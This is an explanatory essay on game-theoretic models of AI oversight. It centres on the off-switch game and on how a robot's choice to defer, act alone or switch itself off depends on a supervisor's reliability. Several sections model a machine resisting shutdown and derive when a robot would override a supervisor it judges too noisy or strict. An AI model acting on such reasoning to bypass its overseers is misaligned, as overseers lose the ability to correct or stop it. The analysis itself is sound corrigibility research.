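# Rationality assumptions in game-theoretic models of AI safety, and what relaxing them costs

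## What game theory assumes about the players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the outcome for each party depends on what the others choose. It developed in mathematics and economics, and AI safety researchers now use it to model situations such as a person supervising an AI system or several states racing to build one. Most of these models assume that every player chooses what is best for it and that all players know this of one another. People, AI systems and states all depart from this assumption. The assumption contains several claims of very different strength, and how much the departures matter depends on those claims.

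### The elements of a game

In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants an outcome, all things considered, including any concern the player has for other people's welfare. The counterpart is the other player, as seen by the player whose decision is being analyzed.

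Players usually choose without knowing what the other players will do. A player's belief is a set of probabilities over the other players' actions. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. An action with the highest expected payoff is a best response to the belief. A player is rational if it plays a best response to the belief it holds.

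This requirement is modest because it puts no condition on the player's goals, and a player who acts sensibly on a false belief still meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats other agents' acts as facts about an uncertain world, much like natural disasters. On that view, games need no concept of rationality beyond the one that applies to a person deciding alone.

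A strategy is a player's full plan for the game. It may be a single action, or a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

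Players may also be unsure of each other's payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi dealt with this in 1967–68 by giving every player a type, which is a set of private characteristics, such as its payoffs, that the model treats as drawn by chance and hidden from the others. In the Bayesian games that grew out of this work, all players choose optimally whatever their type, and no player considers that another might do otherwise. Researchers assume this by convention. Harsanyi's formalism does not require it, and other models with types allow players who choose badly. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use types that fix a player's action as well as its payoffs and beliefs, and some of these types are irrational. They compare the framework to a computer's operating system because it organises what the players do without recommending any of it.

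Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Two colleagues who each read a notice in private have mutual knowledge of its content, while colleagues who hear it read aloud in the same room come close to common knowledge. "Knowing" in this literature usually means assigning probability 1. Strict common knowledge is demanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists several weaker notions that theorists have developed for cases where it seems impossible.

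### Being rational, and others knowing it

Writers often use the phrase "assuming rational players" for three different assumptions, which support different predictions. The first is that a player is rational. The second is that the player's counterpart believes this, which can be false even when the player is perfectly rational. The third is common knowledge of rationality, which concerns the whole group and includes everyone's beliefs about everyone else's beliefs.

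One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never takes a strictly dominated action, because no belief about the others' choices could make it a best response. Conversely, an action that is not a best response to any belief is always strictly dominated, though sometimes only by a mixture of other actions. With three or more players, this converse requires allowing beliefs in which the other players' choices are correlated. Rationality alone therefore rules out strictly dominated actions and no others.

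The next steps use an example game in which Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first. The example comes from the Stanford entry on epistemic foundations, with some payoffs changed.

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **y** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 0 |
| **z** | 0, 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |

Bob does better with l than with r in every row, so if he is rational he does not play r. Ann's action z is worth taking only if she expects Bob to play r. If she knows that Bob is rational, she does not expect this, so we can eliminate z too. In the remaining two-by-two game, neither player has a strictly dominated action, so the elimination stops.

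Each round of this iterated elimination uses one more layer of knowledge about the players' rationality. *Rationalizability*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, shows that one round is justified if everyone is rational, a second if everyone also knows that everyone is rational, and a third if everyone knows that too. Common knowledge of rationality justifies as many rounds as the game allows. The actions left at the end are called rationalizable, and each is a best response to some belief that is itself consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Under common knowledge of rationality, every player takes a rationalizable action, and every rationalizable action is compatible with that assumption.

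Some games require many layers of knowledge about rationality. The same course notes work through a contest in which each student names a number from 0 to 100 and does best by naming two thirds of the class average. The average cannot exceed 100, so in a large class no rational student names more than about 67. A student who knows this names no more than about 44, and so on. Only 0 survives every round of this reasoning, and it takes twelve rounds to bring all surviving numbers below 1. Predicting numbers that low therefore requires rationality plus eleven layers of knowledge about it, which makes the prediction fragile.

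The notes also describe real classrooms, where some students name 100 because they would rather upset the others than win. If a tenth of the class has that aim, and everyone knows it, the regular students' only rationalizable number is about 16.7 and the class average is 25. The original prediction of 0 fails because it assumes the wrong payoffs, even though every student is rational.

### What Nash equilibrium needs

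Elimination is often much weaker than Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies it removes nothing. In the game between Ann and Bob it leaves four outcomes, including (x, c), where each gets 1. Ann might play x because she expects l, and Bob might play c because he expects y. Both are rational, and their beliefs are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. The outcome is still not an equilibrium, because each is wrong about the other's choice and would have gained by switching.

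Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because players can still be wrong about what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows anything about the others' rationality. In one of their examples, two players each correctly expect the other's action and play an equilibrium, although one of them thinks the other is as likely as not to be of an irrational type.

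Knowing the other player's action in advance is a strong assumption, so the main results concern conjectures, which are a player's beliefs about what the others will do. For two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures themselves are mutual knowledge. If Bob thinks Ann might take an action, that action must be a best response to her conjecture, because Bob knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational. The same argument applies to any action of Bob's that Ann thinks possible. Read as mixed strategies, the two conjectures therefore put weight only on best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium.

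Games with three or more players need stronger conditions, because two players may hold different conjectures about a third, leaving it unclear what the third player's part of the equilibrium would be. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore require common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior, which means that all differences between the players' probabilities come from differences in their information. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Counterexamples show that none of these conditions can be dropped, including the requirement that the players know each other to be rational.

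These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Halpern and Moses (2018) recall an older theorem of Aumann's that for every Nash equilibrium, one can construct a model of the players' beliefs in which rationality is common knowledge. They explain that the two results are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because the same equilibrium may also occur in models where rationality is not common knowledge.

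It is harder to explain how players would come to know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows which statistics on customers' bargaining the salesman has seen, though they do not want to make too much of it. Such knowledge is more plausible in a large population with a long record than in a first encounter with a new kind of AI system, where no such statistics exist. An analyst who predicts a Nash equilibrium in that first encounter is assuming much more than that the players are rational.

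### A table in which a small doubt decides

Even when elimination gives a single answer, that answer can depend heavily on what one player believes about the other. In the following game, Row chooses between U and D, Column chooses between L and R, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 10 | −100, 9 |
| **D** | 8, 10 | 8, 9 |

Column gets 10 from L and 9 from R whatever Row does, so a rational Column plays L. If Row knows this, Row plays U, because Row gets 10 from U and 8 from D when Column plays L. Two rounds of elimination leave only (U, L), which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

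Now suppose Row assigns L a probability p that may be less than 1. The expected payoff of U is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, while D yields 8 for certain. Row should play U only if p exceeds 108/110, about 0.982. If the chance of R is 1 per cent, U has an expected payoff of 8.9 and is still the better choice, but at 2 per cent its expected payoff falls to 7.8 and Row should play D.

The prediction can fail even if Column is perfectly rational. If Row believes there is a 2 per cent chance that Column will make a mistake, the outcome is (D, L), although both players have chosen a best response to their beliefs. If Column did make the mistake, Column would lose one point and Row would lose 110.

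A solved exercise in the MIT notes has the same structure. The first player has two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. The second player can take a sure 1 or gamble on an action that pays 10,000 if the first player takes the inferior action and nothing otherwise. Elimination leaves the second player with the sure 1. If each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the action they didn't intend, the gamble pays about 10 on average, and elimination leaves the gamble instead.

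*Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, an experimental paper from 1994, tested whether people maximise their own payoffs and whether they rely on others to do the same. It used a simple two-player game in which one player moves after the other. Nearly all participants maximised their own payoff where they could, but many apparently rational participants were unwilling to rely on the other player to do so. The result does not show what they doubted. They may have feared a careless mistake, or suspected that the other player cared about something besides money, which would change that player's payoffs but not their rationality.

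### The off-switch game with a rational person

In the table, Row gains nothing from Column having a choice. An AI system under human supervision may gain a great deal from the person having one, because the person may know something about the merits of an action that the system does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this possibility. It starts from the familiar worry that a machine with a fixed objective may resist being switched off. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it once it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch even if it does not value its own survival.

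The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth some amount V to the person. It moves first, and can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it announces the action and waits for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | Person presses the switch | Person allows the action |
|---|---|---|
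| **Defer** | 0 | V |
| **Act at once** | V | V |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to do well by the person. But the robot does not know V, the person's type in the terms above, and has only a probability distribution over it. The person cannot write V down for the robot but can choose according to it. There is no penalty for waiting.

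A rational person allows the action when V is positive and presses the switch when V is negative. At V = 0 the choice makes no difference. A robot that defers therefore gets the larger of V and 0. Acting at once yields V and switching itself off yields 0, so neither ever does better than deferring. This means deferring is at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes about V. If the robot thinks V could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better on average than both alternatives.

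Some numbers make the size of the advantage visible. Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 in expectation by deferring instead of acting, because with probability 0.4 the person prevents a loss of 10. The robot learns from the person's decision whether V is positive or negative before any harm occurs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to a theorem of decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

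The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of the action's value. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.9, acting is worth 8 and deferring 9. At 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, a gain of only 0.1. If the robot is certain of V, deferring to a rational person gains it nothing, and deferring is optimal only if the person is sure to choose correctly. The robot's incentive to accept supervision therefore depends on both its uncertainty about what the person wants and its trust in the person's ability to choose accordingly.

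The trust matters because deferring helps the robot only if the person's choice depends on V. If the person allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of its merits, deferring would be worth 2p in the numerical example, never more than the 2 from acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider the intermediate case, in which the person makes random errors and the robot sometimes does better by not deferring.

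The argument requires that the robot and the person both be rational and that the robot believe the person is. It does not require common knowledge of rationality. The person moves last and can ignore what the robot believes. The same two rounds lead to (U, L) in the table, and in both cases the step open to doubt is the first mover's confidence that the second is rational.

### Ways of not being rational

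A counterpart can fail to be rational in different ways. It may choose the best action most of the time but make random errors. In the off-switch game, this is a person who knows what the action is worth but occasionally presses the wrong button. Over many similar decisions, the errors scatter around the right choice, so an observer can infer what the person was aiming at.

Systematic bias is different because the errors all go the same way. If a person overrates every proposal by 12 points, an action worth −10 looks like +2. The person therefore allows everything, and deferring to them is worth 2, no more than acting at once. Asking again would not help, because the person would make the same error. An observer who knows the bias can correct for it, but will otherwise mistake it for a preference.

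A counterpart may also lack stable preferences. A person might approve an action in the morning, reject it in the afternoon with no new information, and stand by both decisions. The first two kinds of failure assume that there is a number V that the person gets wrong. Here V may not exist, in which case neither decision can be called an error.

The first two kinds of failure correspond to bias and variance in statistics. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this division to language models. Bias is the part of a model's error that is consistent across repeated attempts at the same task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper measures the share of total error that comes from variance, which is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. The experiments generally took at least 30 samples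 per question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became. AI systems of that generation therefore showed both kinds of failure, in proportions that varied with the task.

However, the method needs a right answer, because bias can only be measured against a target. Hägele and colleagues had no target for open-ended safety questions, such as how a model would respond to disconnection, so they could measure only how much the answers varied. Widely varying answers are equally consistent with a model that expresses a settled preference erratically and one that has no settled preference.

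## Describing an irrational person as a rational one with other payoffs

When a player seems to choose badly, a modeller can keep the assumption of rationality and change the payoffs. This works well for the students who named 100 in the guessing contest, because they wanted to upset the others and a payoff can represent that. It works less naturally for a supervisor who presses the wrong button by mistake, because the supervisor did not want to press it. The modeller can still choose payoffs that make the mistake rational, and one analysis of the off-switch game relies on this.

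### The case for keeping players rational

Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, accepts that experiments regularly find foolish and inconsistent choices, and asks why assuming rationality has still been so fruitful. One answer is that nobody had developed a theory of human foolishness that was both reliable and easy to use. Myerson also expects people to come closer to perfect rationality in the long run, when the stakes are high. That is only partly reassuring for AI safety, where the stakes may be high but supervisors have had little time to learn how a new system behaves.

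Myerson finds a different argument more compelling. Social scientists want to evaluate institutions as well as predict behaviour. If a model contains foolish people and something goes wrong, the modeller cannot tell whether to reform the institution or educate the people. But if everyone in the model understands the situation and pursues their own welfare, and something still goes wrong, the institution must be at fault.

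The off-switch game can serve the same purpose. If the person is rational, a robot that is unsure whether V is positive or negative does best by deferring, so if it disables its switch, the problem lies in the robot. If the person were careless, it would be unclear whether to redesign the robot or retrain the person. This argument holds only if the payoffs that people act on also measure their welfare.

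### Turning doubt about a player into a lottery

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the usual tool for describing an unknown player. In one of its examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on its beliefs about the other's costs, on its beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own costs, and so on without end. A model that represents every layer of beliefs separately is extremely cumbersome.

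Harsanyi replaces the layers with a lottery over types, a change known as the Harsanyi transformation. A firm's type covers its costs, its finances and its information about the other firm, and both firms know the lottery's probabilities. The firms now know all the rules of the game and lack only the result of an earlier chance move, like card players who cannot see each other's hands. Theorists already had methods for analysing such games.

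The lottery does not have to be a real event. Harsanyi notes that one can equally imagine each player coming from a hypothetical population of mixed types. For an AI system with an unfamiliar supervisor, this would be a population of possible supervisors, some more careful than others.

Types can represent many things, including what Harsanyi calls psychological attributes. A modeler can also rewrite other kinds of ignorance as ignorance about payoffs. Suppose one side in a battle does not know whether the enemy can use a certain strategy. The modeler can treat the strategy as always available, but give the enemy an extremely low payoff for it whenever the enemy could not really use it. The enemy then never chooses it, so the prediction is the same.

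*Bayesian Games* (2005), a set of extracts from a 1991 textbook by Myerson, cites a 1985 proof by Mertens and Zamir that, under some technical assumptions, there is always a set of types large enough to contain all the players' private information. Nobody can therefore prove that a particular conflict is impossible to model as a Bayesian game, although an accurate model may be extremely difficult to construct. The proof concerns what the players know and believe. The types in these games choose optimally by convention, so a modeller can include a mistake only by writing it as a payoff.

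### The p-rational person

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) describe an irrational person holding the switch as a rational one with other payoffs. They object that the original analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is not fully game-theoretic, because its treatment of human error "contradicts the axiom of rationality in game theory". They also consider two of its assumptions unrealistic, namely that the robot's belief about V follows a normal distribution and that the person's errors follow one particular formula.

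Their alternative starts with a "p-rational" person, who chooses the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. They attribute the errors to inconsistent preferences or to a lack of time to process information, as in share trading that happens in milliseconds. They argue that the definition is general because any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of choosing wrongly.

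Let u stand for the person's payoffs, so that allowing the action is worth V and stopping it is worth 0. Under the reversed payoffs −u, allowing is worth −V and stopping is still worth 0. Because there are only two options, the worse one under u is the better one under −u. A person who chooses correctly with probability p therefore behaves exactly like one who maximises u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. Wängberg and colleagues call a person who maximises −u anti-rational, but a person who always maximises either u or −u is rational in the formal sense of always choosing the option with the higher payoff under their own payoffs.

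In the new game, chance draws V, as in the original, and then draws the person's payoffs. The person knows both results and the robot knows neither. Wängberg and colleagues group the possible values of V by sign, which leaves four cases. The table shows them for the running example, in which the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person is right with probability q, here 0.8.

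| Value of the action | Person's type | Person's choice if the robot defers | Result for the robot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | rational | allow | +10 | 0.48 |
| +10 | anti-rational | stop | 0 | 0.12 |
| −10 | rational | stop | 0 | 0.32 |
| −10 | anti-rational | allow | −10 | 0.08 |

The person and the robot have the same payoffs if the person is the rational type, but they play a zero-sum game if the person is the anti-rational type. The robot has to choose without knowing the person's type. Its expected payoff is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 from deferring, compared with 2 from acting at once.

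### When the robot acts alone

Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers:

- g, the probability that the action is good, meaning that V is not negative
- a, the average value of a good action
- b, the average harm from a bad action, written as a positive number
- r₊, the probability that the person is right when the action is good
- r₋, the probability that the person is right when the action is bad

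Acting at once is worth ga − (1 − g)b. Deferring is worth gr₊a − (1 − g)(1 − r₋)b, because the person allows good actions when right and bad ones when wrong.

The printed version of the theorem has r₋ in the last term where its own proof has 1 − r₋. The rule that the paper then gives for acting alone omits a term, and in that form no robot could ever satisfy it. The correct rule is easy to derive, because deferring and acting lead to different results only when the person stops the action. If the action was good, stopping it loses a gain, and if it was bad, stopping it averts a harm. The robot therefore prefers acting to deferring when

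g(1 − r₊)a > (1 − g)r₋b.

The left side is the expected gain lost to wrong stops, and the right side is the expected harm averted by right ones.

In the running example, with r₊ and r₋ both equal to q, deferring is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. This exceeds the 2 from acting only if q is above 0.6, the probability that the action is good. Whenever gains and harms are the same size and the action is more likely good than bad, deferring is better than acting only if the person is right more often than the robot would be by always acting. If the probability of a good action rises to 0.9, the person has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

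Under this rule, the robot sometimes has a strong reason to avoid a strict supervisor but never has a reason to avoid a lax one. Suppose the person stops every bad action but approves good ones only with probability r₊. Deferring is then worth 6r₊ and acting alone is worth 2, so the robot acts alone if r₊ is below one third. It overrides a supervisor who has never let a harmful action through, because that supervisor also blocks too many useful ones. If the person instead approves every good action and stops bad ones with probability r₋, deferring is worth 2 + 4r₋, which is never less than the value of acting alone.

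The robot can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. If a bad action costs 100 instead of 10, acting alone is worth 6 − 40 = −34, so the robot prefers switching off to acting. Deferring is worth 6q − 40(1 − q), which is positive only if q exceeds about 0.87. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot switches itself off. It always defers to a person who stops every bad action and approves at least some good ones.

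### Errors that depend on the size of the stake

The theorem implicitly assumes that the person's approval is unrelated to value among good actions and to harm among bad ones. It needs this assumption because it multiplies the average value of a good action by the share of good actions that the person approves, and treats harm from bad actions the same way.

The theorem's formula can be wrong when the person's chance of approving a good action depends on how much the action is worth. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, so they still average 10. The person approves the small ones half the time and the large ones always, which makes r₊ equal to 0.75. The formula then gives 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 as the value of deferring when the action is good. The true value is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (1 × 19) = 9.75. The formula is too low because the person errs only on the actions worth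 least. If the person always approved the small actions and approved the large ones half the time, the formula would still give 7.5, but the true value would be 5.25.

The error can change the robot's decision. Suppose the person from the test stops only one in five of the actions worth −10. With the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives deferring a value of 0.6 × 7.5 − 3.2 = 1.3, so the robot would act alone, which is worth 2. But the true value of deferring is 0.6 × 9.75 − 3.2 = 2.65, so the robot should defer.

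Wängberg and colleagues make the mistake when they group the values of V by sign. Their justification is that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number never changes the player's choice. This is true of the person, who knows V and needs only its sign, but the robot doesn't know V and has to average over its possible values, so an action worth 19 must count for more than one worth 1. Before the grouping, their game lets the probability of error vary with V and gives the correct result.

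Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise are also the kind researchers most often assume. In the original paper, the person occasionally chooses wrongly in unimportant situations. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds random noise to the value of each option, and the person chooses the option that then looks best. If the noise in the comparison follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the person approves an action worth 1 about 54 per cent of the time and an action worth 19 about 97 per cent of the time, which is close to how the person in the test behaves.

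The original analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids the problem. They calculate the value of deferring by multiplying each possible value V of an action by the probability that the person allows it, then averaging the results. This method works for any pattern of errors and gives 9.75 in the test. It also means the robot needs only two numbers instead of five, the average of V and the average of V when blocked actions count as zero. In this game, describing the person as rational therefore gives another way to present the problem but adds no new predictions.

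### More than two options

The proof that a p-rational person is equivalent to a randomly drawn rational one covers only two options. Suppose the person can also approve a small trial, which is better than stopping the action but not as good as allowing it in full. A person who maximises u allows the action in full, and one who maximises −u stops it, so someone who mistakenly chooses the trial is maximising neither.

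Wängberg and colleagues could reply that chance can draw from a longer list of payoffs, including some that put the trial first. Economists call this kind of description random utility. Chance draws a complete ranking of the options, and the person picks the highest-ranked one available. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes this as drawing a "choice type" and then making that type's choices. The randomness can represent one person's changing assessments or differences among many people. For any single set of options, random utility can reproduce any choice probabilities, because chance can rank each option first with the required probability.

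This redescription can fail when the same person faces several sets of options. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 90 per cent of the time. No lottery over rankings can produce these choices. Any ranking that puts z above x must also put z above y or y above x, and each of those has a probability of only 10 per cent. Rankings with z above x can therefore have a total probability of at most 20 per cent, well short of the required 90. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that conditions of this kind, known as triangle inequalities, characterise random utility for pairwise choices among three options.

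Random utility also implies that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. If a ranking puts full approval above both stopping and a trial, it also puts full approval above stopping alone. Yet a nervous supervisor might give full approval more often when a trial is also offered, perhaps because the trial makes the proposal look more responsible. *Deliberately Stochastic* models people who randomise on purpose because they prefer a mixture of options to any single one. Adding an option must sometimes make an existing one more popular with these people, so random utility cannot describe their choices.

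Even when a random utility model fits a person's choices, it may be wrong to call that person rational. Suppose each choice follows one of three rankings, drawn with equal probability: x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y. The person then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. This pattern is unremarkable in a population, since three people with different tastes would produce the same figures, but in one person it looks like confusion. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) ranks random choosers by how consistent their choice probabilities are, and its results imply that some random utility models fall short of the highest rank. This cycle is one example, because someone at the highest rank who usually chooses x over y and y over z must also usually choose x over z.

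### Whether the anti-rational person is a fair description

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon criticise the model more directly in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). They accept that it is more rigorous than the original as game theory, but call the setting artificial because real people who choose badly are not trying to minimise their own utility.

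Wängberg and colleagues could answer that the anti-rational type is only a device for describing a single choice. With two buttons, pressing the wrong one is the same act as minimising utility, whatever the person was thinking. The critics also rely on types. In their signalling game, where the person first sends the robot information about their preferences, chance draws both the person's utility and the noise that disturbs it, so this person too maximises payoffs that chance has altered. This person is more realistic because the noise seldom reverses an important decision, whereas reversing the sign of u turns a gain of 19 into a loss of 19 as easily as a gain of 1 into a loss of 1.

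The defence is weaker once the person makes more than one decision. If chance draws the person's type only once, an anti-rational person is wrong every time, and a robot that noticed this could always be right by doing the opposite of what they chose. If chance draws a new type for each decision, the person's errors are scattered and the robot can't do this. Both versions give the same numbers in a single game, so the modeller has to decide which one describes the supervisor before applying the result to repeated supervision.

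Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot learns nothing about the person's preferences, although learning from human behaviour is central to the research programme the off-switch game belongs to. The model does contain what the robot would need to learn. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, approval raises the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to about 0.86, and a press of the switch lowers it to about 0.27. But the robot can't use this information because the game ends with the person's choice. The robot also couldn't work out the 80 per cent within the game. The person's reliability is given as part of the model, though in practice it may be the hardest thing to find out.

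A deeper difficulty is that the model needs one set of payoffs to predict the person's choices and another to measure their good. When an anti-rational person stops an action worth +10, they appear to have done well under the payoffs they act on, because they receive 0 instead of −10, but by their real interests they have lost 10. The robot serves those real interests, so the two can be opponents in a zero-sum game even though the robot is trying to help. A robot designed to maximise the payoffs that explain the person's behaviour would work against the person whenever they made a mistake.

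Harsanyi's treatment of unavailable strategies offers only limited support here. The extremely low payoff he assigns to such a strategy is also fictitious, but the player never chooses the strategy and so never receives the payoff, whereas an anti-rational person does receive the fictitious payoffs. Game theorists also use types with unusual payoffs to model other players, such as those committed to one course of action in a repeated game. These types cause no trouble as long as the payoffs serve only to predict behaviour, but in the off-switch game the payoffs must also measure the person's welfare, which is the robot's whole objective.

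Separating the two sets of payoffs also removes Myerson's main reason for assuming rationality. He blames the institution for any loss because the people in it are pursuing their own welfare, but an anti-rational person is not. If deferring to such a person ends badly, the modeller still cannot tell whether to change the robot or train the supervisor.

*Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) sets out conditions under which an observer can infer from a person's choices both their true preferences and their tendency to make errors. One function represents what the person wants, and another describes how likely they are to choose each option. A robot could act on the first function and use the second to decide when to defer, but this model drops the assumption that the person always chooses what is best for them.

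## Replacing perfect choice with noisy or limited choice

A modeller can also leave the payoffs alone and weaken the assumption about how people choose. In the off-switch game, V then still measures both what the person wants and what is good for them, but the person does not always pick the better option. The modeller no longer needs two sets of payoffs, but has to specify how people make mistakes, and the results depend heavily on that specification.

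### The logistic choice rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic choice rule, the most common rule of this kind. The person allows an action worth V with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−V/β)).

The noise level β measures how random the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational, and as β grows the probability that they allow an action approaches one half, whatever the action is worth. At β = 10, the person allows an action worth 1 about 52 per cent of the time, one worth 10 about 73 per cent, and one worth 50 more than 99 per cent. The person therefore makes fewer errors when more is at stake.

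Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea of noisy choice to psychological experiments in which people judged the relative intensity of two lights or two sounds. The judgements tended to follow the true difference but became erratic when it was small. An early rule set the probability of choosing each option equal to its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs. That rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change if every payoff rises by the same amount. Options worth 1 and 3 are chosen with probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent, but adding 10 to each payoff changes these to about 46 and 54 per cent.

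The logistic rule solves both problems by giving each option a weight of e^(payoff/β) and making its probability proportional to that weight. It also works for more than two options. If allowing an action is worth 10, running a small trial is worth 6 and stopping the action is worth 0, a person with β = 10 chooses them about 49, 33 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively.

The same probabilities result if a suitable random disturbance affects the value of each option and the person picks whichever then looks best. The logistic rule is therefore a random utility model, and it cannot describe a supervisor who approves more often when a trial is also an option. Unlike in the case of the anti-rational person, the modeller here interprets the disturbance as error, so the robot's objective remains V.

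### How much noise the robot tolerates

In the running example, with stakes of +10 and −10, acting at once is worth 2 and deferring is worth 10q − 4, where q is the probability that the person chooses correctly. The logistic rule now determines q.

| Noise level β | Probability of a correct choice | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 2.2 |
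| 24.7 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The robot stops deferring once β passes 10/ln(1.5), or about 24.7, where q falls to the threshold of 0.6.

The robot tolerates less noise as it becomes more confident. The threshold falls to about 4.6 when the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, and to about 2.2 at 0.99. If the robot is certain the action is good, deferring is worth 10q, which is less than 10 at any noise level above zero, so the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

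At the other extreme, a robot that thinks its action is equally likely to be good or bad defers to the person at every finite noise level. Acting and switching off both have an expected value of 0, but deferring has a positive one because even a very noisy person is right slightly more than half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about V follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

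v × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled).

The slope is the rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, V, so it measures how strongly the decision depends on V. The person overrules the robot by stopping an action it would have taken or allowing one it would have abandoned. The second term is what the robot's expected loss would be if these interventions were unrelated to V.

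The robot's belief in the running two-value example has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96. For a normal belief with the same mean and variance, deferring to a rational person gains 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0. The first term shrinks as the noise grows, and the gain falls to zero at β = 24. The threshold in the two-value example is 24.7, so it does not depend much on the exact shape of the robot's belief here.

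How much noise the robot tolerates depends on the stakes. If all stakes are ten times larger, it tolerates ten times as much noise. Suppose instead that only the bad action becomes worse, and its value falls to −100. A person with β = 24.7 still approves the good action 60 per cent of the time but now stops the bad one about 98 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth about 2.9, so the robot defers. If the person were right 60 per cent of the time whatever the stakes, deferring would be worth −12.4 and the robot would switch itself off.

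The logistic rule is optimistic in making supervisors most reliable where errors would be most harmful. That is plausible if the person can see how bad the action is but occasionally slips, and much less plausible if the danger is hard to recognise, because the person's errors then have little to do with the stakes. A toddler, for example, would be no better at stopping a car before a serious crash than before a wrong turn.

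A designer can make the robot more tolerant of noise in the human's choices by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this tradeoff in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy observation of V. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, and the loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

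### When every player makes errors

In these calculations, only the person makes errors. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, consider games in which all players make errors and allow for one another's. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities come from applying a rule, such as the logistic one, to expected payoffs, which depend on the other players' choice probabilities. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that the probabilities players expect of one another match their actual choice probabilities.

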